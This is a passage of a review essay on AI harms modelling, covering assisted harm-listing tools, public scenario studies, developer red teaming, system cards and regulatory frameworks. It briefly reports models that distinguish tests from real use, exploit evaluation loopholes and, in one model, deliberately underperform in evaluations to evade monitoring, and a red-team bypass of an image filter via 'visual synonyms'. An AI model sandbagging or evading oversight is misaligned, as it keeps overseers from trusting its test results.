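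| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Remedies listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Novelty of risks (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

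Govers and colleagues report that, for the chatbot, the AI assistant helped teams produce 48% more "impacts", but this figure includes benefits and remedies. Teams with the assistant listed more than twice as many benefits but only 20% more risks. For the kidney system, the reported increase in impacts is 22%, although the paper's own counts give 41% (138 against 98), and risks rose by just 10%. Raters found the chatbot risks listed by teams with the assistant significantly more plausible and severe, but not more novel. For the kidney system, neither plausibility nor severity differed significantly. Govers and colleagues suggest that the assistant helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions.

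With so few teams, the differences could easily come from the people in them, since one talkative nurse in a group of five might add more risks than any software. The raters agreed better than those in the Farsight study. Govers and colleagues report an overall Kendall's W of 0.71. W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly raters rank a set of items. It is not directly comparable with kappa, because two raters can rank harms in the same order even if one gives every harm a higher score.

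The assistant also affected how people felt about the product. After the workshop, members of the chatbot teams that had the assistant were less anxious and more confident in their ability to assess risks. They were also more comfortable with using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97). Their greater comfort may be reasonable, since they had listed more remedies, but it is an awkward result for an exercise meant to reveal harms, especially as the assistant had helped them find many benefits.

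Most participants wanted to think of their own ideas before asking for help. Those who tried an early version of the assistant that interrupted with suggestions found it intrusive, and one called it "patronising". Teams mostly used the final version when stuck or short of time, and one participant noticed that people were "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. Govers and colleagues also found that the risks people raised were more often about society and the long term, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could do. A team that relied too heavily on the assistant might therefore miss the harms that are hardest to find by testing a model.

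### A language model as teacher and judge

Human ratings take time and, as the Farsight study found, can be inconsistent. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) described a system for which a language model did most of the rating. The system recommends past incidents that could help a team assess a new product. It uses 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC database and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. For each recommended incident, a language model writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the new product and suggests ways to prevent it.

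GPT-4o first describes every product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. RiskLens then calculates a score:

relevance = S(sum of the weights of matching features + text weight × similarity of the descriptions + a constant)

The function S converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To set the weights, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on six criteria, and trained the system to reproduce those ratings.

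They then compared RiskLens with a simpler method that uses only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o judged the recommendations, which were not labelled with the method that produced them. It rated RiskLens better in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%) for products that had not been used in training, and in 128 of 150 (85.3%) for products added over the following 20 months. For an email marketing tool, for example, RiskLens recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method recommended one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

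GPT-4o supplied the ratings used to train RiskLens and also judged the comparisons, so RiskLens should do well whether or not GPT-4o's preferences are sensible. Tang and colleagues checked 50 of the comparisons themselves, with one author judging them and a second verifying the answers. The human judgements matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases, with a kappa of 0.71. If that rate held for all the comparisons and every disagreement counted against RiskLens, people would still prefer RiskLens about 72% of the time. RiskLens therefore probably does find more relevant incidents than the simpler method, although that method is a weak competitor and two of RiskLens's own designers made the check.

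Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people, all familiar with AI, to assess a product with RiskLens. Participants rated their assessment plans higher afterwards on all 11 measures, from completeness to confidence. But they were rating their own work, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the task.

In response to participants' comments, the researchers added 13 features, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the country concerned. They also retrained the system and revised the judge's criteria to reflect those comments, and the system's success rate rose to 91.4%. Because the system and the criteria changed together, the rise does not show that the recommendations improved. Not all the new features had much influence. One participant had insisted that "Country matters" because laws differ, but the retrained system gave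 a matching country a weight of only 0.09, compared with 0.84 for a matching deployment setting.

### More harms, or the right ones?

There is a good case for a longer list of harms, even if many of the additions are poor, because missing a serious harm can be far worse than reading a silly suggestion. Silly suggestions are also sometimes useful. Farsight generated a suggestion that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain complex investments to their victims. Some participants dismissed this as unrealistic, but one defended far-fetched suggestions because they helped with thinking about who else might use a tool.

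However, people have limited time and sympathy. Another Farsight participant said people have an "empathy quota", and warned that making them aware of harms without giving them a way to act might displace more useful work. Suppose a team can fix five problems before launch. A tool that lengthens its list from 10 harms to 13 helps only if at least one of the new harms belongs in the top five and the team recognises that it does. Farsight's experienced raters could not agree on which harms were likely or severe, so there is little reason to expect a hurried product team to do better.

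Language models can help people list more harms, and the Farsight study suggests that some of the benefit lasts for at least a few minutes after people stop using the tool. But nobody has yet shown that the additional harms are the right ones. None of these studies checked whether the listed harms later happened. Tang and colleagues had some of the data to do so, since their products date back to 2023 and their incidents run to June 2026, although few small products ever appear in an incident database. The studies also didn't ask the people a system would affect to judge the harms, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such people, or experts in the relevant field, would ideally have rated the harms in their study.

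## What do affected people and the public foresee?

Most of the people who listed or rated harms in those studies worked in technology or had studied it. AHA!'s crowd workers were an exception, but they only finished sentences about situations researchers had set up. Other researchers have given more of the work to people with no special knowledge of AI, because such people know the settings where a model will be used and will bear much of the harm.

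People affected by a technology can know about risks that its developers might not think to ask about. A tenant with a violent partner, for example, knows who else reads her phone. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that "lay stakeholders", people with no professional link to a technology, can describe how harm arises where they live and work. The argument is stronger for a general-purpose model than for a loan scorer, because the model's developer can know only a fraction of those places. Experts can also be biased. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites research showing that their forecasts lean towards what they would like a technology to do.

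Fairness might also justify public participation, even if the public foresees little that experts missed. The people who would be hurt have a claim to be heard when someone decides which risks are worth taking.

### Stories about the news

Researchers can find out what people foresee by having them write scenarios, which are stories that each describe a possible future without predicting it. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) trace scenario writing back to military planning in the 1950s. They found 59 computing papers from the previous decade that used such methods, 15 of them from 2024.

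In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used scenario writing to study generative AI in the news. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 156 residents of EU countries through an online panel: 52 news consumers, 52 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 52 information technology workers. Participants read an introduction to generative AI, then wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead in their own country, in which the technology harms the news. Each story needed a setting, a plot and characters with goals, and the main character had to belong to the writer's own group. The researchers paid each participant £11, plus £2 to those who wrote the best tenth of the stories.

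The researchers discarded 20 stories that were off-topic and 17 that seemed rushed or written with a chatbot's help. They identified 50 kinds of harm in the remaining 119 stories and grouped these harms into ten themes. Nearly every story described worse journalism, such as errors, sensational headlines or bias. Job losses and political disinformation were common in all three groups.

After writing, participants said whether a legal duty to label AI-made content would change what happened in their story. The groups differed over this, and over some of the harms they stressed:

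| Group | Stories analysed | Harms the group stressed | Labels highly effective | Labels not effective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News consumers | 35 | Damage to wellbeing; not knowing what to trust | 39% | 15% |
| Content creators | 41 | Falling quality of journalism, in the most detail | 34% | 29% |
| Technology developers | 43 | Hacking and other security failures | 44% | 18% |

Participants who doubted the law argued that readers would not notice labels or would not care, and that people who spread lies would leave the labels off. Some who expected the law to work partly compared labels to the warnings on cigarette packets.

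The differences between the groups' stories are weak evidence that the groups foresee different harms. Kieslich and colleagues describe which themes each group stressed but give no counts, and for each of the 50 harms they record only whether a group mentioned it. Suppose 5% of all content creators would write about a particular harm. The chance that none of the 41 creators in a sample would mention it is 0.95^41, or about 12%. With 50 harms and three groups, several harms would probably be missing from a group's stories by chance.

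The stories are more useful as accounts of how harm happens. In one, a journalist uses an AI tool he knows may be unreliable because doing the research himself would take longer. In others, publishers cut costs, staff stop checking, and readers can no longer tell what is true. A taxonomy entry for "misinformation" leaves out the journalist's reasons, which anyone trying to prevent the error needs to know.

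Kieslich and colleagues are only partly right that earlier lists missed these economic pressures. DeepMind's 2021 list already covered lost jobs and income, so the stories mostly add detail to a known category. They add more on addiction, which both consumers and creators wrote about and which DeepMind's list barely mentions.

No story mentioned the environmental harms of AI. If one in 40 writers had been inclined to mention them, the 119 stories would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that did. The instructions did direct writers' attention to the news, but several expert lists include environmental harms. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that scenario writing should complement expert work, not replace it.

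### What if nobody builds it?

Those participants wrote only about harm from using AI. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also asked what harm would follow from not using it. The study surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited from five ethnic groups and two age bands. Participants imagined an AI much like the chat models of the time and a far more capable one five to ten years away. They listed about 2,000 tasks in all for the two AIs, and each participant picked the task they thought AI would change most.

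For that task, they described the benefits, the harm if somebody misused the system, and the harm if it worked badly. They then described the harms and benefits if nobody ever developed AI for the task. They rated the size of each effect, then decided whether development should go ahead.

This procedure suits a general-purpose model because participants supply the uses as well as the harms. About 46% of the tasks for the present-day system concerned personal life, such as planning meals around a family's diet, while only 5% concerned work. A developer who thinks mainly of business customers could easily overlook the harms of personal uses.

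When participants imagined misuse, their most common worries included manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health, each mentioned in about one in eight answers. When they imagined a system that worked badly, 24% mentioned physical harm and 21% financial trouble. Mun and colleagues compared the answers with Solaiman and colleagues' categories. Participants added some harms or described them in more detail, including distrust of institutions, but they said less about data workers and the environment. Environmental harm appeared in fewer than 2% of answers, so the news study's instructions probably don't fully explain its absence in that study.

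When participants were asked about the harm of *not* developing their chosen use, 33% described limits on human potential, such as time lost to tedious work, 26% described losing information or services, and 17% saw no harm. But 43% thought that people would grow more without the technology, by learning skills or relying on one another. One participant worried that immigrants would find it harder to get translations, but also thought that more people would try to learn the local language.

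In the end, 83% said their chosen use should go ahead. Mun and colleagues then tested how well each rating predicted this decision. Positive numbers in the table mean a higher rating went with support for development, and numbers further from zero mean a stronger link.

| What participants rated | Link with support for development |
| --- | --- |
| Harm of not developing | +0.27 |
| Benefit of not developing | −0.20 |
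| Benefit of developing | +0.16 |
| Harm if the system works badly | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Harm if somebody misuses it | −0.08 (not significant) |

Most harms modelling covers only the harms in the last two rows, which predicted people's decisions least. When the researchers accounted for participants' confidence, both became significant predictors, but the harm of not developing was still the strongest by far. A company that wants to know whether the public would accept a product should therefore ask what people would lose without it.

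The links don't prove that thinking about a world without the technology changed anyone's mind. Participants answered those questions just before making their decision, so their answers may have been fresh in their minds. General attitudes also mattered. Of those who rejected their chosen use, 55% thought that even the present-day system should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants. The 83% figure doesn't measure approval of AI in general, since participants were judging a use they had thought of themselves.

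### Choosing harms from a list

Open-ended answers are slow to analyse. Mun's team coded about a quarter of theirs by hand and had GPT-4 code the rest. *ECHO* instead gave people vignettes with multiple-choice answers.

The researchers combined five kinds of bias with four stakeholders in each of two fields, disease diagnosis and hiring, to make 40 vignettes. The biases included training data that leave out some groups, test data that don't resemble the real users, and using a system in a setting it was not designed for. The stakeholders were the patient or applicant, marginalised groups of patients or applicants, the developer, and the hospital or company. They recruited 251 students, mostly from computing and other technical subjects, and gave them an hour's lecture on bias and harm. Each student judged two vignettes, choosing up to two harms per question from the taxonomy by Shelby and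 colleagues. ChatGPT answered the same questions for every vignette.

Each cell of the ethical matrix lists a harm if at least half the answers included it or, when no harm reached half, if it was the most popular choice. Many results were unsurprising. When a diagnostic model was too simple for its task, 80% of answers named damage to the patient's health. When a hiring system's tests were unrepresentative, 72% named lost opportunities for the applicant. More interestingly, participants also saw harm to the people who build such systems. In the vignette about using a hiring system outside its intended setting, 56% thought the developer would lose control.

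Each cell in the matrix is based on a small number of answers. The researchers also added harms that statistical tests showed people chose unusually often with one kind of bias. As a result, the hiring matrix lists "technology-facilitated violence" against the developer, with 12% of answers, or about two people out of 17. The researchers report that some participants chose violence when the vignette contained none, so this entry may reflect a misunderstanding even though it passed the test.

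The students were also answering for other people. Most have been patients and some have applied for jobs, but few are likely to have run a hospital. Because the list was fixed, they could not name a new kind of harm. The researchers also removed harms to society as a whole because these are hard to trace to one design decision. They pooled ChatGPT's answers with the students' and left any comparison to future work, so the matrices can't show whether people foresaw harms that a language model would have missed.

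### Rewriting a story under a new law

Stories about harm can also help test a remedy. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett and colleagues took the 50 harms from the news study and had GPT-4 write three stories about each, set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the text of the EU AI Act's article on transparency, which includes duties to label AI-made content, and told it to rewrite each story as if the law were in force. After removing harms that GPT-4 could not portray properly, they had 117 pairs of stories about 39 harms. They recruited 234 Americans, and six people rated each pair.

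Raters' average severity score fell from 3.66 to 3.28 on a five-point scale when the law was in force. It fell most for copyright (0.89 points), followed by loss of autonomy (0.72) and harm to workers (0.63). Ratings did not change significantly for education, security or social cohesion. Raters scored one harm, weariness with the news, as slightly worse under the law. This may be because labels give readers one more thing to think about, but with so few ratings the difference could be due to chance.

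GPT-4's rewrites determined whether the law worked in the stories. In one original story, a fabricated scandal forces a politician out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries a label and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers, and the raters found this less severe. But 29% of the content creators in the news study had said that labels would not help, partly because readers would ignore them. A rewrite based on that view would have left the scandal as damaging as before. The ratings therefore measure how bad people find the future GPT-4 described, which is optimistic about labels.

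In a 2025 follow-up survey, Barnett and colleagues showed members of the public some of GPT-4's stories and asked who should do what to prevent the harm. After merging similar answers, they had 228 proposals for ten harms. They dropped suggestions that no policy could implement, such as families intervening when a relative becomes addicted to AI-made content. A second group of participants rated how far they agreed with each proposal and how urgent it was.

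Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, searched for the best combinations of these proposals for three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. For political manipulation alone there were 31 proposals, and therefore 2³¹ possible packages, or just over two billion. No panel of people could read a rewritten story for each, so the researchers used a language model that they had aligned with the public's earlier ratings. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best packages found so far, looked for those with a high score:

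score = α × fall in perceived harm − β × cost + γ × public support

The fall in perceived harm is a weighted sum of the fall in severity (65%) and the fall in the number of people affected (35%). If a package lowered severity by 0.6 points and the number affected by 0.2 (invented figures), the result would be 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.46. The researchers estimated the costs themselves. The survey measured public support, and the proposal that news publishers should be open about their use of AI scored 19.7 out of 21.

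The weights α, β and γ strongly affected which measures the algorithm selected. With equal weights, it selected only a few cheap and popular measures, but it selected many varied ones when reducing harm counted most. The simulation is useful for seeing how priorities affect a choice, but whoever runs it sets the weights and could set the one for public support to zero. Barnett and colleagues state that their data concern perceived harm, not actual harm, and they offer the packages as a starting point for discussion.

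### How much of this is foresight?

Participants may simply repeat what they have seen in the news. They wrote the 2023 stories after months of coverage of ChatGPT, and Kieslich and colleagues are not surprised that every group wrote about disinformation and lost jobs, since both were widely discussed. The researchers had also told participants in the study's introduction that generative AI has problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and all three appeared in the stories. Some Polish participants connected AI disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine, which probably reflects both local knowledge and local news.

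A good story can also make a harm seem likelier than it is, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. A plot that needs five independent events, each with an even chance, has only about a 3% chance of happening. Yet the news study gave its bonus to stories that were specific and believable, which encourages writers to add detail. Plausibility ratings don't solve this problem. In the 2024 study, raters gave GPT-4's original stories 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility and the rewritten ones 3.91. Both kinds of future may well be possible, but the scores don't help us decide which to expect.

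Defenders reply that scenarios are meant to widen the range of futures people consider, not to estimate their probability. There is some evidence that human writers do this. When Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten stories about harm to wellbeing without specifying which harms to cover, nine were about mental harm and none was about physical harm, which the human writers had included. When they asked specifically for physical harm, GPT-4 still wrote about anxiety and paranoia. It also failed to produce suitable stories about discrimination, possibly because of its content filters.

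The reply is a good defence of using stories to extend a list, but it is less convincing for the 2026 simulation, which turns stories into scores. A story in the simulation needs a plausibility rating of only 3 out of 5, and Barnett and colleagues report that fewer than 0.1% of cases fell below this. Above that threshold, an unlikely harm counts as much as a nearly certain one if both seem equally severe and widespread, so the scores can't show which harm a government should tackle first.

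The samples are a more serious weakness, because the main reason for participation is to hear from people whom experts overlook. Of the 119 writers in the news study, 106 described themselves as white and 84 had a degree. The researchers invited only fluent English speakers, though participants could write in their own language. Mun's team balanced its sample by ethnicity but recruited online, in English and only in the United States. All of these studies would probably have missed a tenant who reads little English and rarely uses a computer, although such a tenant is among those most likely to lose a home after bad advice from a chatbot.

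Kieslich and colleagues suggest developing workshops with charities and interest groups to reach such people. This would be slower than an online survey and produce fewer stories, but a housing charity about to launch a chatbot doesn't need a sample of the whole public. It could invite a dozen of its clients, provide an interpreter, and ask each to tell a story in which the chatbot makes things worse.

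## What do developers do before release?

A company that trains a foundation model has to consider harms from all the chatbots built on it, whereas a housing charity can ask a dozen tenants how its one chatbot might hurt them. Large developers follow fairly similar routines to anticipate these harms. Staff analyse the risks, outside experts suggest others, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and engineers turn the findings into automated tests. The company then publishes a system card, a document that describes the released system, its known risks and its test results. Along the way, developers have to narrow each imagined harm to something a tester can observe.

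### The pattern set by GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes the work in between. The company consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, law, education, healthcare and disinformation. It chose these fields partly because of risks seen in earlier models and partly because users were increasingly interested in them. The company began testing with a guess about which areas were most dangerous and revised it as results came in. The experts tested both an early version of the model and later versions with more safeguards.

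The card lists 12 areas of risk, which OpenAI examined in very different ways:

| Main way of examining the risk | Areas |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests | False statements; harmful content; privacy |
| Probing by experts | Stereotypes and unequal service; disinformation; weapons; cybersecurity; unplanned abilities such as self-replication; use with other software |
| Forecasting | Faster and less careful competition between AI developers |
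| Mostly discussion | Economic effects; overreliance |

To test for harmful content, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to draw out material such as hate speech or advice on self-harm. Software and human reviewers then judged the replies. The tests were useful during training because engineers could repeat them on each new version of the model. But OpenAI acknowledges that its assessment ignored the context of use, so it concentrated on content that could do harm in any context. That includes a letter threatening rape but not a polite, accurate letter asking a landlord for repairs, even if the tenant loses the home as a result.

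The experts' tests also measured GPT-4's abilities. In the weapons tests, the experts researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours. They did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to build a weapon.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect the race between AI developers. The forecasters expected a further six-month delay and a quieter launch to reduce competitive pressure. The exercise was unusual because it examined the consequences of releasing the model, which tests of the model's replies could not reveal. OpenAI called the method experimental.

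The two areas in the last row cover much of the social harm named in earlier lists. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to automate some jobs, and planned to monitor this through surveys and experiments on workers' performance. Its passage on overreliance covers people who trust wrong answers or lose skills. OpenAI leaves much of the remedy to downstream developers, and advises them to consider how a model's apparent personality affects users. The passage does not cover cases like that of the widower who gives up his friends for a chatbot.

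OpenAI handled some harms by banning certain uses. Its bias testing focused more on stereotypes than on unfair decisions about jobs or loans, while its usage policies prohibited using the models for high-risk government decisions and for legal or health advice. The charity's chatbot for tenants would probably have broken those rules. A ban takes much less work than modelling a harm, but it protects tenants only if the company enforces it, and people with an eviction notice will ask a chatbot for advice anyway.

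### Who thinks of the harms?

OpenAI acknowledged the limits of its expert panel. Most members had advanced education or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought its recruitment probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The studies of public participation had similar problems with their samples, which are harder to excuse because those studies were trying to reach the public.

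Red teaming is the search for flaws by people or programs that deliberately try to make a system misbehave. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organised it. OpenAI's staff generally choose the first areas to test, since they have seen the early results and know where the model is likely to improve on its predecessor. Ideally, each area comes with a starting hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what", which is close to a harm statement. Outside testers can then refine the hypothesis or add new areas.

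Some testers receive a fixed subject and a particular kind of attacker to imitate. Others receive open-ended instructions. Both groups record the prompt, the model's output, the type of problem and a risk rating, usually in a set format so that engineers can build automated tests from the results.

Open-ended exploration finds problems that nobody had listed. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice when it replied. Testers of the image generator DALL-E evaded its ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

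Testers can notice a behaviour like voice copying within minutes, but they have little chance of discovering how six months of nightly conversation affects a lonely man. The timing of access also limits what they can test. Testers who get an early version can still influence training, but that version may behave quite differently from the final product. The most faithful test uses the finished system with all its monitoring in place, but by then the public is using it.

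Google DeepMind gave foresight a more explicit role in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that developers need theories and frameworks to organise the many kinds of risk before they can evaluate a model sensibly. A developer without such a framework will probably test whatever is easiest to measure. The paper also argues that similar methods work for established harms, such as bias, and emerging ones, such as dangerous abilities, so the people who study them should not work separately.

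Google staff wrote impact assessments for the first Gemini models, according to the company's 2023 technical report. They based the assessments on the 2021 DeepMind list, similar exercises at other companies, expert advice and unstructured attempts to find weaknesses. The assessments covered factual accuracy, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biological risk and representation, and staff updated them as the models developed.

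In May 2024, a month after the holistic report, Google DeepMind published a separate safety framework for severe harms from a few powerful abilities. It added harmful manipulation to the framework in 2025. At least on paper, the company now handles severe harms separately, which departs from the advice against silos.

The other change affects every developer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when pushed to evade monitoring. Researchers worry about this mainly in tests for dangerous abilities, but it could also affect tests for social harms. For example, a model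 that recognises a mental-health test might answer more carefully than it would with a real user.

### What the cards of 2026 test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, includes results on user wellbeing, child safety, mental health, bias, election integrity and political even-handedness. The company also tested whether the model would help with surveillance or covert influence campaigns in multi-turn conversations. Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor on both, better in conversations about biological weapons, and about the same on child safety and mental health.

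Mental health shows how a harm moves from discussion to testing. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for advice on self-harm, but when it released GPT-5 in August 2025 it was still working on better tests of how a model responds to distress. By then, an update to an earlier model, GPT-4o, had drawn complaints for excessive flattery. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added benchmarks for mental health and emotional reliance. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and an updated model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

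OpenAI did not publish its first dedicated evaluations for users under 18 until August 2026, in a card for updated GPT-5.6 models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both include such tests, along with mental-health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. Simulated conversations can catch problems that single-reply tests miss, but they are a poor substitute for following real people for months.

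Job losses are harder to test for. A developer can test whether a model translates well, discuss what that might mean for translators, and publish figures on how people use the model. But the number of jobs lost also depends on employers, prices and what rival companies release.

When developers find a social harm in testing, their fix may cover only one product. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in its own chat product, and said it was working on the problem in training. In September, Anthropic again found that such instructions improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests.

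That is a quick and sensible fix for people who use Anthropic's website. A housing charity that builds on the same model writes its own instructions, so its product presumably lacks the fix unless the charity adds something similar. The charity therefore needs to know which safeguards are in the model and which are in the product, and the developer can explain this in a card.

Test results can also be wrong. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of tests on health questions, because it had run the tests with a faulty configuration. The card had been public for 19 days. To its credit, OpenAI recorded the revision in the change log, but a downstream developer who had already chosen the model for a health product might not have looked again.

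The space these cards give to each topic is a rough guide to priorities, though a familiar test needs less explanation than a new one. In the September card for Astra, health and mental health take up about two pages. Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitorability (how well people can detect it if it doesn't) together take up about fifty. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) put its assessment of biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities near the front.

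### What official texts ask for

The most demanding official text is the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models whose effects could spread widely. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers can sign the code to demonstrate compliance, and that those who do must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria.

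The code sets out much of harms modelling as a procedure. A developer identifies the systemic risks of its model, writes scenarios for how each could come about, models and estimates the risks, tests the model, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

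Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include risks to public mental health and to non-discrimination, so emotional dependence could qualify. But a developer always has to examine weapons risks, whereas it examines dependence in depth only if it first decides that the risk is systemic. That decision is likely to matter more for social harms than any later step.

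The generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards institute, gives more prominence to everyday harms. Published in July 2024, it lists 12 risks, including false statements, bias, privacy, environmental effects and "human-AI configuration", which covers overreliance and emotional entanglement. The profile is voluntary and suggests more than 200 actions for managing these risks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, but this did not withdraw the profile. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the broader framework that the profile supplements.

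ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals and society, but sets no requirements that an auditor could certify. An organisation following it documents the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, the people it could affect, and the likely benefits and harms. The standard therefore suits the charity's chatbot better than the model behind it. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier AI standards, most of which were written for narrow systems.

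According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, and New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks from January 2027. The strength of a law that holds developers to their own frameworks depends on what those frameworks commit them to.

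### What companies promise and what they report

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

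Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks, without describing how anyone would notice a new kind of threat. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. The researchers also found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions, without a clear justification.

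These scores measure promises, and a company may do more than it promises. OpenAI's account of red teaming describes letting outside experts explore freely, which is an obvious way to find unknown risks. The graders also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they used a standard that people at SaferAI had helped to develop. But if a company does search for unfamiliar harms, it could easily promise to keep doing so. Without that promise, it can drop the search when a launch is running late, and nobody outside will know.

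The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so they don't cover most social harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports from developers and 183 evaluations that appeared after release, using the seven categories that Solaiman and colleagues proposed for base systems. It also included interviews with developers. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental effects. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously.

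One advantage of this division of labour is that outsiders have less reason to flatter the product. But their evaluations come after people have started using the model. Outsiders also cannot find out for themselves where the training data came from, what training cost or how the company treated the workers who labelled data. In the interviews, developers said that disclosing this information tended to get low priority unless customers or regulators wanted it. A study of reports cannot show how much companies test privately, so the decline may partly reflect less publishing rather than less testing.

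Ziosi and colleagues help explain why progress has been slow. In their review, they sort the open problems into those on which scientists disagree, those where new AI practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people know what to do but have not done it. Documentation seems to belong to the last group. Model cards have existed since 2019, but they still describe the adoption of model and system cards as uneven.

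### Should severe harms come first?

Developers have a limited number of testers and weeks before a launch. Some people think they should devote most of these to harms that would be severe and irreversible, such as a biological attack. A developer can correct a model's biased replies after launch, but correcting a model that had helped someone release a pathogen wouldn't contain the pathogen. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, and the SaferAI researchers point out that some AI harms could be too large or too permanent to allow that kind of learning.

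Expert opinion gives this position some support. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) draws on a survey in which 272 specialists in AI risk rated 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. They thought that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. There are hardly any past cases to check these judgements against, but a company would still need a good reason to ignore them.

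Different groups can also reasonably specialise. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 safety report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright, which the previous edition had covered. They wanted to complement other work on those subjects, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. Their report still covers social harms involving labour markets and human autonomy.

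Critics reply that specialisation works only if somebody assesses the other harms before release, and the study by Reuel and colleagues suggests that often nobody does. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues had already complained that governments gave speculative catastrophes too much attention. Correcting common harms later also means that the first users suffer them, and some, such as a tenant's loss of a home, are not reversed by improving the model.

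Neither side can settle the matter with arithmetic, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a release has one chance in 100,000 of enabling an attack that kills a million people, which gives 10 expected deaths. Suppose bad advice from the same model also kills one in every 10 million of its 500 million users, or 50 people. The common harm then looks five times worse. But if the chance of the attack is really one in 10,000, its expected deaths rise to 100 and the attack becomes the greater harm. Nobody can estimate either rate well enough to rule out a tenfold error.

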